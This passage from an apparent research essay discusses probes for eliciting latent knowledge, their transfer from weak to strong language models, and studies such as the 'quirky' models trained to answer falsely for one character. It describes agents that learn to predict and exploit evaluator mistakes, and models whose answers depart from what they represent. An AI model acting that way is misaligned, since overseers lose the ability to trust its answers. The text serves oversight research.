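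- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every such agent becomes an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method has no preference among agents that do equally well in training.

The second theorem does not rule out methods with an inductive bias, and Friedl and colleagues list feedback based on a model's internals as future work. Probes are one way to use those internals. A penalty on vector length biases logistic regression towards concepts that vary a lot in the activations. A learned map is biased towards vectors that reproduce the weak probe's scores. Neither bias is towards honesty itself, so whether it helps depends on how the model represents truth. The theorems also assume that the agent and the evaluator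 describe the world with the same variables, so they do not cover concepts that only the stronger model has.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead proposes to break the tie by training a model under oversight of varying quality and indicating the quality each time. After training, people can then ask for the behaviour that an ideal evaluator would reward. This relies on the model extrapolating correctly beyond the best oversight used in training.

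### Probes trained on easy questions

Researchers can measure which rule a probe learns by building models whose answers differ from what they represent. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it mentioned Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob calls a sum correct only if its first digit is one too high. The researchers ranked the questions in each of the twelve tasks by difficulty.

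The researchers trained probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so the labels fit both. The best method, logistic regression on pairs of prompts that end in opposite answers, recovered 89% of the gap between probes that follow Bob's answers and probes that follow the truth. It still recovered 75% when trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Recovery was also higher for more capable base models.

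Probes in the middle layers usually kept following the truth, while those in later layers sometimes switched to following the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer whose AUROC above chance, on the training type of question, is at least 95% of the best layer's. The late layers probably dominated the joined-layer vectors in the Llama test, because residual-stream activations usually grow with depth. This makes it more likely that the probe from the 1B model detects the coming answer.

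Training without labels did not avoid the problem. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores, and it needs labels only to decide which end means "true". It recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all questions, including Bob's. Mallen and colleagues had more success with a different aim, detecting unusual patterns in the probes' outputs. Their detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95, without any examples of untruthful behaviour.

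These results come from favourable conditions. The models had learned the relevant facts before they learned Bob's mistakes, and light fine-tuning may leave such knowledge largely intact. When the researchers updated all the weights instead of a small add-on, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. Recovery also varied by task, from 92% for review sentiment to 40% for science questions, excluding two tasks whose floor and ceiling were too close for a reliable figure. Even the hard questions had answers that people could look up or compute.

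In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation methods under harder conditions. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B had to identify correct solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers added a remark that a character agreed with one randomly chosen solution. The remark lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense mostly by less than 2. In another experiment, most methods sorted political statements by leaning even when the prompt asked whether they were factually correct. The methods seem to find whichever feature is most prominent in the activations.

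Canavan and colleagues trained one probe only on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 on Llama-3.1-70B. So the same easy labels can produce a much better probe on a stronger model, without transferring a probe from the weaker one. But most methods, including ones trained on easy labels, were about as confident on political opinions, which have no correct answer, as on mathematics. Someone without labels for the hard task would not notice this misplaced confidence or the effect of a misleading feature.

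### Training a new probe on the old labels

Mallen et al. and Canavan et al. both train a probe directly on the strong model's activations for the labelled texts, which is the alternative to transfer raised in the first section. This probe can use all the strong model's dimensions, and the weak probe's mistakes do not affect its labels.

Bakker and Louizos's results support this alternative. The 70B model's own probe scored 96.0, compared with 94.8 for the one from the 1B model, and on two-option TruthfulQA the target models' own probes scored more than 16 points higher. The anchors also came from the labelled training questions, so the 70B model already had to process 300 or 1,000 of them. Running all 6,000 questions in the largest training set through a 70B model, at about 100 tokens each, takes roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ operations, or minutes on the few GPUs needed to hold the model.

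Training a new probe on the strong model does not solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The probe learns from questions that people can answer, and on questions they can't, it may follow the model's output or a person's likely belief. Transferring a probe has the same weakness and adds errors from the map between the models. Transfer would be better than retraining only if it made the probe generalize better from easy questions to hard ones. That could happen if features that two models share are more likely to be about the world than features found in only one. The small effect of the shorter prompt on transferred probes hints at this, but the benefit might come only from detecting the answer the model is about to give.

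Retraining seems harder when the labels describe a model's own behaviour and the strong model rarely fails. Researchers can still feed the weak model's unsafe replies to the strong model, record the activations and train a probe on them. This probe detects unsafe text that the strong model processes, which may differ from unsafe text that it generates, so the probe would need testing on the strong model's few available failures.

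### Cases where alignment adds something

Alignment is most useful when no one can run the strong model on the labelled texts. For example, a hospital might have labelled records it cannot share, and a company might have a model it won't release. The hospital could train a probe on an open model and send the company only the vector, and the company could fit a map between the two models on public texts. Alignment is also useful if someone has kept the probe but lost the labelled texts. The transferred probe could work well for concepts that both models represent, but it would have the limits described above for anything beyond the weak model's judgement.

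Other labels depend on what happens inside the source model and cannot be determined from any text. Mallen and colleagues knew when their models' answers departed from what the models represented, because they had trained the models to do this. Nobody can label the same thing in an ordinary strong model. A probe for this departure would be an interesting test of transfer, because the old labels cannot be used to train a new probe on the strong model. The probe would transfer only if a small model trained to imitate Bob and a strong model that gives untruthful answers for other reasons represent the situation similarly.

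A carried probe can also serve as a second opinion. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method for eliciting knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than existing sources, as long as it makes different mistakes. If a carried probe and the strong model's native probe disagree about a text, a person could examine that text first. Even a carried probe that only reproduces the weak model's judgements may help in this way, because its disagreements with the native probe will include both cases where the strong model is more accurate and cases where the native probe is wrong.

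None of the experiments in this section tests a model on questions that exceed human ability. Mallen and colleagues explain that this is impractical where experts struggle, because there is no ground truth to compare with. Some fields have answers that people cannot find unaided. In chess, for example, a strong engine can evaluate such positions. Researchers could label only positions that ordinary players judge correctly, train one probe on a strong chess-playing model and transfer another from a weak one. They could then compare the two probes on positions where expert players are wrong and the engine is right.
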